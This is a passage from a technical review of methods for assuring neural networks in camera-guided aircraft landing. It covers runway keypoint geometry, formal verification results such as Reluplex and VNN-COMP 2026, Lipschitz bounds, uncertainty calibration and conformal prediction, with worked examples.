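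The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Locatello and colleagues in 2020. They learned an encoding from varied pairs, then trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled examples in which one irrelevant factor never changed. For instance, they trained it only on red objects and tested it on objects of every other colour. Accuracy was generally lower than with an ordinary test set but well above chance, and better-disentangled encodings tended to do better. This suggests that disentanglement can help when developers have many varied pairs but only a small, biased set of labels. Valentin builds his pairs from the labelled images, so it is unclear whether he would get that benefit.

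### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes a network's internals readable more directly. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, and another part computes the answer from those concepts alone. The labels fix what each predicted value means, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. An engineer can also correct a wrong value by hand and see how the answer changes.

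*Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) compares such concept-based methods with disentanglement and warns that unsupervised disentanglement can settle on any of infinitely many encodings, depending on biases that nobody controls. Concept models avoid this problem but require a label for every concept in every training image. They can still learn shortcuts, because a network can learn to predict a concept from the background as easily as an offset. A concept score can also encode more than the concept it is named after. For example, 0.8 could come to mean "present, in the afternoon", and a trained second part could then use the time of day in its prediction.

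If the concepts for the runway are the offset and the yaw, the bottleneck model is an ordinary supervised network. Useful concepts lie between the pixels and the answer, such as the positions of the runway's corners in the image. Once a network has found the corners, the system can use geometry to calculate the offset and yaw from those image positions and the corners' surveyed locations, without a second network.

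### Runway features and ordinary geometry

Most current work on camera-guided landing is organised this way. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, divides the task into finding the runway, locating its features precisely in a cropped image, and computing the aircraft's position. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a similar chain. A detector proposes candidate runways, each with a confidence score and keypoints, and the program keeps the highest-scoring candidate if its score is above a threshold.

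A simplified case shows how geometry separates offset from yaw. Let o be the offset to the right in metres, θ a small yaw to the right in radians, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. A point on the centreline D metres ahead appears at a horizontal distance from the image centre of

x = −f·(o/D + θ)

Yaw moves near and far points by the same amount, while offset moves near points more. Subtracting the positions of two points, at distances D₁ and D₂, removes the yaw:

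x₂ − x₁ = f·o·(1/D₁ − 1/D₂)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, points 100 and 1,000 metres ahead, and an offset of 5 metres, the difference is 45 pixels. An error of one pixel in that difference changes the calculated offset by 11 centimetres, but by 6 metres if the two points are 3 and 6 kilometres away. The formula works whether or not crosswind makes offset and yaw vary together, so the geometric stage doesn't need Valentin's second assumption.

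To calculate all six numbers of position and orientation, a solver searches for the pose at which the known corners, projected into the camera image, come closest to the corners the network found. Such solvers have weaknesses too. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), altitude estimates from the camera were less reliable, so the developers took the height from the aircraft's barometer and used it to improve the other estimates. An end-to-end network has no such obvious place to add a second instrument.

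Valentin's later work on runways uses the geometric approach. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of propagating uncertainty from the image features to the pose. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents and evaluates the network that finds the runway corners, which was trained on labelled corner positions without an autoencoder or image pairs.

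For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the grid positions. The average can fall between grid cells, which allows precision finer than a pixel. With three standard networks as a base, the mean error was between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels in 224-by-224-pixel crops. The usual alternative, a fully connected final layer, gave errors between 1.46 and 10.59 pixels. All the models ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

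The geometry also provides a check, because four corners give eight image coordinates and a pose has only six unknowns. The network can therefore predict corners that no single pose fits. In one image, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits both that position and the near corners, so the solver's best fit left large discrepancies. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation images, the discrepancies were clearly separate from those of normal predictions.

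Valentin and colleagues point out that the check fails if the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated, because the fit can then be perfect even though the pose is wrong. A parallel runway of the same size could cause this, since its corners are consistent with one another but belong to the wrong runway. A shortcut that shifts all four corners together could also go undetected.

These measurements are better evidence than any available for the disentangled design, but they come from an easier test than a real landing. The team randomly split the training part of LARD, a public data set of landing images, into training and validation sets. According to ANITI, that part contains synthetic images of 33 runways. The same runways therefore very probably appear in both sets, and a network that had learned features specific to those runways would still score well. The team calls for further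 validation on real images.

The task also differs from the one in Valentin's thesis. The 2025 system works during the approach. According to the 2025 paper, the calculation becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitude, and standard solvers are suitable for approach angles of at least 1 degree. An aircraft already rolling along the runway has passed the near corners, so a geometric version of the thesis example would have to use other features, such as the sidelines and centreline markings.

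Work in 2026 has mostly added to this structure. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) freezes a trained keypoint network and adds small outputs that estimate each keypoint's uncertainty. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) aims to certify poses mathematically, so far on simulated images. Data remain a weak point. *LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that studies of camera-only landing typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Without that description, an outsider can't tell which shortcuts a network could have learned from the images.

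## Networks with mathematically proven properties

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof about a network's weights to show that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the images collected. The proof requires an exact definition of both the set and the property.

A verification property consists of an input set X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. A network satisfies the property if no input in X leads to an output in Y. The strict claim of inherently safe design is nearly the same, so a proof is the best evidence a developer could offer for it.

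Most research concerns one kind of property, the absence of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network's answer wrong. To exclude them around one image x₀, developers let X be all images in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε. For the runway network, Y could be all offsets more than half a metre from the estimate for x₀. A network with this property is locally robust at x₀.

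### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Many networks apply a function called ReLU to the sums in each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a developer wants to prove that y stays below some limit.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. The second ReLU's output has the same range, so y is at most 0.4.

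The bound from interval propagation is correct but loose. The first term can reach 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.4, and the second only if x₂ is 0.6, but interval propagation treats the terms as if their x₂ values could differ. The true maximum of y is 0.2, so a developer who needs y to stay below 0.35 gets no proof this way, even though the property holds. Such a method is incomplete. Any proof it finds is valid, but failing to find one doesn't show that the property is false.

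Splitting the input set tightens the bound. If x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the two terms are at most 0.2 and 0.1. If it lies between 0.5 and 0.6, they are at most 0.1 and 0.2. Either way y is at most 0.3, which proves the property. With n equal slices of x₂, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2/n. Branch-and-bound automates this: it computes a bound for each piece, sets aside the pieces that satisfy the property, and splits the rest.

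Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. The leading tools keep track of linear formulas as well as ranges. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.1. Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3

Now x₂ cancels, and y is at most 0.3 without any splitting.

A complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. One such method splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is active (its input is positive) or inactive. This gives four cases here, and in each one the network is a linear formula. With both ReLUs active, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. With only one active, y is also at most 0.2, and with neither active, it is zero. The maximum is therefore exactly 0.2. If the developer had required y to be below 0.15, the same search would have returned a counterexample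 such as x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5. However, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

This line of work began with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other traffic. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

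Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't exclude a fault between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties of the networks. In principle, a proof for a network with 300 ReLUs could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets ReLUs have inconsistent values, repairs them one by one, and splits into cases only when it has repaired the same ReLU repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

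They checked ten properties. One states that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, and ran out of time on the other four. They also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Two properties were false. One of these concerned a single network, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulation. The team planned to retrain that network. A later hybrid design keeps the table as a fallback.

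Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs. The checks took much longer when larger changes to the input were allowed. At one input, a proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 properties, and a tool solved one by proving it or producing a counterexample within the time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%) using linear bounds combined with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

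The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. The weights column gives the approximate number of stored parameters. Where the limits could vary, the time shown is an average.

| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | Time per property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
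| Indoor images, tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | about 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

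Tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu since 2017, when *Reluplex* failed to solve some of the properties. Three tools solved all of them within the time limit, usually in seconds. But the winner's overall share of 94% slightly overstates what the tools can do, because almost a third of the properties concern the very small sentence classifiers. Without them, the winner's share is 91%. The 94% is also not an estimate of how often a proof would succeed in practice, since the people who propose the problems often filter out the easy ones.

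A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the properties unsolved for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. No tool proved any property of the networks that classify traffic signs.

Verifiers also have bugs. The winner gave one incorrect verdict, and another strong tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most properties with counterexamples and warn that this set may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

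Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the installed network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof can fail on the computer. *Reluplex* itself used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the error small but no guarantee. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that other programs can check. Such proofs would help a certifier assess a tool like the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months using an AI coding assistant. It had no incorrect results, but an authority would want better grounds for trusting it than a good record in one competition.

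### Properties fixed by the design

Developers can avoid much of this search by building the property into the network. The most common example is a Lipschitz bound, which is the limit L on the network's rate of change. Each layer has its own bound, and multiplying these gives a bound for the whole network. If the training program rescales the weights to keep every layer within its limit, the developers know L without running a verifier.

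Products tend to be loose, as the small network above shows. If we measure an input change by the largest change in any single input, each ReLU can change by at most twice that amount, and adding the two ReLUs gives L = 4. At the centre of the input range, where both inputs are 0.5, y is 0. Each input can move by at most 0.1, so L = 4 gives an upper bound of 0.4 on y, the same as intervals give. The smallest valid L is 2, which would give the exact maximum of 0.2.

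In a runway example, the input is a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the difference between two images is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and L is 0.5 metres per unit. If every pixel changes by 2/255, which is barely visible, the images differ by 224 × 2/255, or 1.76 units, and the estimated offset moves by at most 0.88 metres, so the bound is useful against sensor noise. If a shadow darkens 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each, the images differ by 50 units and the limit is 25 metres. This is more than the whole range of offsets, so the bound doesn't help against shadows.

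A small L also limits how accurate the network can be. Suppose that in haze, images taken 10 metres apart across the runway differ by only 10 units. The network's position estimates for them can then differ by at most 5 metres, so at least one must be wrong by 2.5 metres or more. Bi-Lipschitz encoders add a lower limit, so clearly different images can't get nearly the same encoding.

Monotonicity means that raising a given input never lowers the output, or never raises it. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and one property to check was that predictions move in the right direction when certain readings change. Developers can guarantee an increasing output by allowing only non-negative weights between ReLU layers, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the weights. However, such a network can represent only convex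 functions, which never flatten off as the input rises, so practical designs need a more flexible construction. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce monotonicity. The tools found a counterexample to every property in a separate set of 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

Monotonicity is of little use in a network that estimates an offset from runway images, because a pixel's brightness has no fixed relation to that offset. A brighter pixel may belong to a centreline, a cloud or a patch of snow.

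Certified training makes local robustness easier to prove. At each training step, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a neighbourhood of each image, often by interval propagation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss those bounds allow. Researchers report both standard accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of up to ε alters the class.

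On handwritten digits, training a network to be verifiable lowers its standard accuracy only slightly. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods for changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness. A network trained on adversarial examples had 99.4% standard accuracy, and 93.8% when the researchers attacked it. Its certified accuracy was about zero, because the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with interval bounds had 98.5% standard accuracy and 93.8% certified accuracy, so the two networks seem about equally robust, although a verifier can prove it only for the second.

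Photographs are much harder. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

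Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so certified training for changes of up to 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The wide network's lower certified accuracy at 2/255 may be partly due to the verifier, which timed out on 14% of the images. Accuracy may fall less when a network estimates an offset instead of classifying photographs, but a developer would have to demonstrate this before accepting the loss.

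### A taxiing aircraft and a model of its camera

None of these properties says whether an aircraft stays on the runway. That depends on a loop in which each estimate changes the steering, the steering moves the aircraft, and its new position changes the next image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified such a loop. (This is Sydney Katz, who later worked with Valentin on camera-guided landing; Guy Katz led the work on *Reluplex*.)

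Their aircraft is a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, much as in Valentin's example. A fixed rule turns these into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The input set is hard to define. Stating the permitted ranges of p and θ takes only four numbers, but specifying which images the camera might deliver would, according to Sydney Katz and her co-authors, require defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

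They trained a second network, a generator, to do this instead. It takes p, θ and two further numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible, and it produces an image. Connecting the generator to the control network gives a combined network with four inputs in place of 128 pixels. The proof then proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide all combinations of p and θ into small rectangles.
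2. For each rectangle, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
3. From the equations of motion, work out every rectangle the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark a rectangle as possibly unsafe if it leads off the runway or into another such rectangle, and repeat until no more marks appear.

Steps 2 and 3 overestimate where the aircraft can go, so a marked rectangle may actually be safe, but every unmarked rectangle is safe under the model. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and comes close to the centreline within a few seconds.

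This proof holds for images the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. To make verification feasible, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) also had to reduce colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16 pixels and replace its first generator with a smaller one.

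The proof therefore also assumes that the generator can produce every image the real camera delivers. A generator with too little variety makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers fewer of the images the camera could deliver. One of the simplified generators that Sydney Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of this problem. To check how well a generator reproduces the training data, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check can't detect conditions that the training data themselves may lack, such as a wet runway.

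Later tools have made the calculation routine. In the 2026 competition, nine tools solved all 60 properties of a combined generator and taxiing controller from this line of work. But the assumption about the generator is still as hard to justify. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may meet.

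### Guarantees from learning theory

Generalization bounds limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data its developers have, provided both come from the same distribution. They do not require a description of the images. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems, discussed them in two joint reports on design assurance for neural networks in 2020 and 2021. The bounds appeal to certifiers because they offer a formula that connects the amount of data and the complexity of the model to its expected performance in service. Such a formula could support learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data.

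A simple version shows both the attraction and the problem. Suppose training selects one network from N possible ones, using n independent images. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on those images by at most

√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the formula gives about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images.

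The formula is so loose because it allows for the worst network that training could have picked, however unlikely. Tighter bounds use the size of the weights or the path that training took, and some give meaningful values, but often only for networks that developers have compressed or trained for the purpose. Developers can instead freeze the network and test it on 100,000 fresh images. There is then only one candidate, so ln N is 0 and the margin is 0.4 percentage points. This result is useful, but it comes from ordinary testing, so it is still far from 10⁻⁹ and still depends on the mix of images. Because both approaches limit only an average, they give no guarantee for a particular landing.

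### From "proved" to "safe"

Local robustness can be proven even when a network's estimate is dangerously wrong. Suppose the runway network estimates an offset of 3 metres when the aircraft is 7 metres from the centreline. A proof of local robustness then shows that every similar image also gives an estimate near 3 metres. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but this requires labels, which images captured in flight do not have.

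The neighbourhoods in these proofs are also very small compared with ordinary changes in the camera's view. If the aircraft turns slightly and a painted line moves one pixel to the side, the pixels along its edge change from dark to white. This change is far larger than 8/255, so the next frame of the same landing usually lies outside the set that the proof covers. Proofs around thousands of test images could therefore cover none of the images from a real flight.

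Even with well-defined inputs, the property may be wrong. Guy Katz and his co-authors tried to prove that if the other aircraft is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. This was their other false property, and it failed on 35 networks. They then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the error was in the specification. Their successful proofs also did not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which the researchers left for future work.

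Much of this depends on the choice of input. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, and an engineer can state their ranges as precisely as for any conventional program. Some changes to an image can also be described exactly. The competition's indoor images come from a dense three-dimensional model of a room, from which the proposers calculated how each pixel can vary as the camera moves. Tools solved 99 of the 100 properties for these images, so proofs can cover everything the camera sees between two positions if someone has a model of the scene.

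The movements were tiny, though, in some cases a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At that size, 20 metres of offset requires a million intervals and 30 degrees of yaw requires 60,000. Checking all 60 billion combinations at one second each would take about 1,900 years for one runway in one light. The high success rate suggests that larger movements are feasible, and runway work may need much less precision than this benchmark. But the geometry covers only camera position, so snow, glare and tyre marks would each need a separate model.

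In the runway example, proof is more promising after perception has reduced the image to an offset and a yaw, because the controller then has only two inputs, both with known ranges. Developers can try to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the estimated offset is within, say, 1 metre of the truth and the estimated yaw within 1 degree. This proof does not require defining a runway in pixels. It also gives the perception network a precise target, but testing and the monitor must still check whether the network meets that target on a given image.

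## Uncertainty estimates as a warning of error

A proof about the steering controller can assume that the estimated offset is within 1 metre of the truth, but a monitor has to check that assumption on each image. The simplest monitor uses a second output of the network, an estimate of how large its error may be. For example, the network might output an offset of 3.0 metres with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 3.6 metres. The monitor accepts this offset because the interval extends only 0.6 metres to either side, but it would reject an offset whose interval extended 2 metres to either side. This works only if the intervals are wide whenever a large error is likely.

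### Noise and ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. If fog hides the far end of the runway, no amount of training will let a network locate it exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which Varshney and Alemzadeh want designers to reduce. A network trained without snow may misplace the corners of a snowy runway that a pilot can see clearly. More training images reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

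Most networks learn to estimate their errors from the errors they make in training. For one coordinate of a runway corner, let e be the error in pixels and σ the standard deviation that the network outputs. A common loss is

½(e/σ)² + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, about 1.2 for σ = 2 and about 1.5 for σ = 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical error on similar images. But the loss covers only training images, so it does not constrain σ on other images. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* works within this limit, and its uncertainty outputs describe errors under the conditions of the training data without separating data noise from model uncertainty.

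### Calibration, sharpness and dispersion

In his thesis, Valentin takes three definitions from the statisticians Gneiting and Katzfuss. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 95% intervals should contain the truth 95% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are, regardless of the truth. Dispersion compares the width of those distributions with the spread of the observations.

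Calibrated uncertainty estimates can still be useless as a warning of error. If the true offsets are spread evenly between −10 and 10 metres, a network that outputs "−9.5 to 9.5 metres" for every image has perfectly calibrated 95% intervals, but they give no indication of which images are more likely to produce errors.

To test dispersion, developers compute for each image the share u of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. If the predicted distributions are correct, u is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls in their tails, so u collects near 0 and 1 and its variance rises above 1/12. Distributions that are too wide lower the variance.

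For safety-critical systems, Valentin makes the calibration requirement one-sided. If T(p) is the interval that the network gives for probability p, and y is the truth, then

P(y lies in T(p)) ≥ p, for every p between 0 and 1

An interval that is too wide may cause a needless rejection, but one that is too narrow can let a dangerous estimate through. A network could satisfy the rule by always giving the full range, so developers need a separate limit on interval width.

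The runway-corner network that Valentin and colleagues presented in 2025 did fairly well by these measures. They trained it on 10,093 images and validated it on 1,261. Its typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel, and its stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, though slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%. If the true spread is 20% larger than stated, a stated 95% interval covers the truth about 90% of the time. The 20% figure comes from the validation images, so it would have to be confirmed on new images.

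They also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, because many small independent causes add up. On everyday photographs, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* found that a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors more probability, fits better. The difference is large for rare errors. If a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom are scaled to have the same 95% interval, an error at least 2.5 times the half-width of that interval has a probability of about one in a million under the normal distribution and one in 450 under the Student-t. Good calibration at 95% is therefore weak evidence that a model gives the right probability to the errors most likely to put an aircraft off the runway.

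Uncertainty in the corners must also be converted into uncertainty in the aircraft's position. In a 2024 comparison of ways to do this, Valentin and colleagues found that a fast linear approximation gave sharp, calibrated results but could be overconfident in some scenarios. Adding a Kalman filter, which combines successive estimates using the aircraft's expected motion, improved sharpness by 50% and kept the predictions calibrated on average. Such filters usually treat errors in successive frames as independent. If a shadow misled the network in the same way for ten seconds, the filter could therefore narrow the combined interval without improving the estimate.

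### Calibration on average and in each condition

A network can be calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in some conditions. In an example adapted from Valentin's thesis, let x be the part of the day, from 1 (dawn) to 5 (dusk), and let y be the error of the estimated offset in metres. The error is normal with mean x − 3 and variance 1, so the estimates err to one side at dawn and to the other at dusk. The network ignores x and always predicts an error with mean 0 and variance 2. That variance is correct overall, because the noise contributes 1 and the differences between parts of the day another 1. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 metres, to either side of zero.

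| x | Share of images | Mean error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dawn) | 1/16 | −2 m | 78.0% |
| 2 | 4/16 | −1 m | 96.2% |
| 3 (midday) | 6/16 | 0 m | 99.4% |
| 4 | 4/16 | 1 m | 96.2% |
| 5 (dusk) | 1/16 | 2 m | 78.0% |
| All | 1 | 0 m | 95.1% |

For a pilot landing at dawn, the error would fall outside the interval 22% of the time instead of 5%. A network that took the part of the day into account could predict mean x − 3 and variance 1. Its intervals would extend only 1.96 metres to either side and have 95% coverage at every x.

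Valentin requires calibration for meaningful factors such as the time of day, but not for every conceivable x, because some causes of error are impossible to observe.

### Valentin's acceptance test

His test has four steps:

1. Check coverage and dispersion over all test images, with a 10% tolerance.
2. For each labelled factor, divide the images into subgroups of neighbouring values, with at least N images in each.
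3. Repeat both checks in every subgroup.
4. Count the failures and compare them with the number that chance would produce.

Valentin chose the sample size N by simulating perfect predictions and counting how often they failed the coverage check. The failure rate was 64% with 100 samples, 31% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000. He concludes that about 10,000 samples give a false rejection rate of roughly 1%, but he ran only 100 trials for each size, and two failures in 100 are compatible with a rate from 0.2% to 7%.

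The last step uses the binomial distribution. If a perfect model is given 100 checks, each with a 1% chance of failing, the probability of six or more failures is about 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% threshold Valentin suggests, so the model would be rejected after six failures but not after five. But if all five concerned landings at dusk, chance would be a poor explanation. Developers should repeat failed checks on new images as well as counting the failures.

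Rare conditions make the sample size a serious problem. If wet runways at night make up 0.1% of the images, getting 10,000 images of them means collecting 10 million in total, and the validation set of Valentin and colleagues is too small for even one subgroup. A camera that takes ten images a second would record 10,000 in 17 minutes, but these would come from a handful of landings and be nearly identical.

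When a condition has too few images, the test merges it with its neighbours, and the tolerance can then hide a complete failure on that condition. Suppose 4% of a subgroup's images come from a scratched lens and none of their intervals contain the true value. If the other images are perfectly calibrated, the 95% intervals contain the true value for 0.96 × 95%, or 91.2%, of the subgroup's images. The subgroup easily passes with that coverage, and it would normally pass the dispersion check too.

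The tolerance doesn't suit a safety requirement, because it applies to coverage rather than misses. A 95% interval passes if it covers 85.5%, which allows nearly three times the stated share of misses. A 99% interval passes at 89.1%, which allows about eleven times the stated share, and a 99.9% interval can miss about 100 times as often as stated. At low probabilities the same tolerance is strict. A 10% interval must cover at least 9%, and with 1,000 images a perfect model fails this about 13% of the time. The need for 10,000 images therefore comes mostly from narrow intervals on which no safety decision would depend.

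It would be better to limit the excess in misses. If q is the stated miss rate, then to allow 10% more misses than stated, with a 1% false rejection rate, developers need roughly

n ≈ (2.33/0.1)² × (1 − q)/q

images. This is about 10,000 for a 95% interval, 54,000 for a 99% interval and 540,000 for a 99.9% interval. For a subgroup that already has 10,000 images, the stricter check at 95% costs nothing extra.

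### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage even if the network's own uncertainty estimates are poor. Developers freeze the network and set aside n calibration images that played no part in training. If α is the miss rate they will accept, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the calibration images and compute a score for each, such as the size of the error in the offset.
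2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In operation, output the interval from q below the estimate to q above it.

With 99 images and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.4 metres, every interval extends 1.4 metres to either side of the prediction. The interval for a new image then contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

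The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. As *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes, this is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what is left. If the images are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest.

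Small miss rates need large calibration sets, because k can't exceed n. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 images, and one in a billion requires about a billion. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and *CLEAR* (2025) warns that very small sets often give much lower coverage than the target. With 19 images and α = 5%, q is the largest error, and the probability that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

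The guarantee is an average over images too. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the method can't provide intervals conditional on a particular input. In the dawn example, a conformal interval would extend about 2.77 metres to either side, and 22% of the errors at dawn would still fall outside it. Developers can divide each error by the network's σ before sorting, which widens the intervals on difficult images, but the guarantee remains an average.

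In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around the runway. Later stages process only what is inside the box, so it has to contain the whole runway. They computed a separate margin for each of the four sides and divided the permitted miss rate equally among them. With a target of 70%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and the type of margin. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. On a precision measure that counts only boxes containing the whole runway, the original detectors scored about 1% and the enlarged boxes 53% to 57%.

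This is a large improvement, but about one box in four still cut off part of the runway. A landing system would need a much higher target and therefore wider margins. The calibration and evaluation images also seem to have come from the same test set, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work at an unfamiliar airport.

A margin doesn't help when the detector misses the runway. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this criticism of conformal methods that count only the objects the detector found. If a detector finds 95% of runways and its boxes cover 95% of those, they cover only about 90% of all runways. *SCORE* (2026), on flight in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, adds that no finite margin can guarantee coverage where a sensor is blind. In dense fog, the only valid interval for the offset is the entire permitted range, and narrowing it requires a second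 sensor.

### Coverage when conditions change

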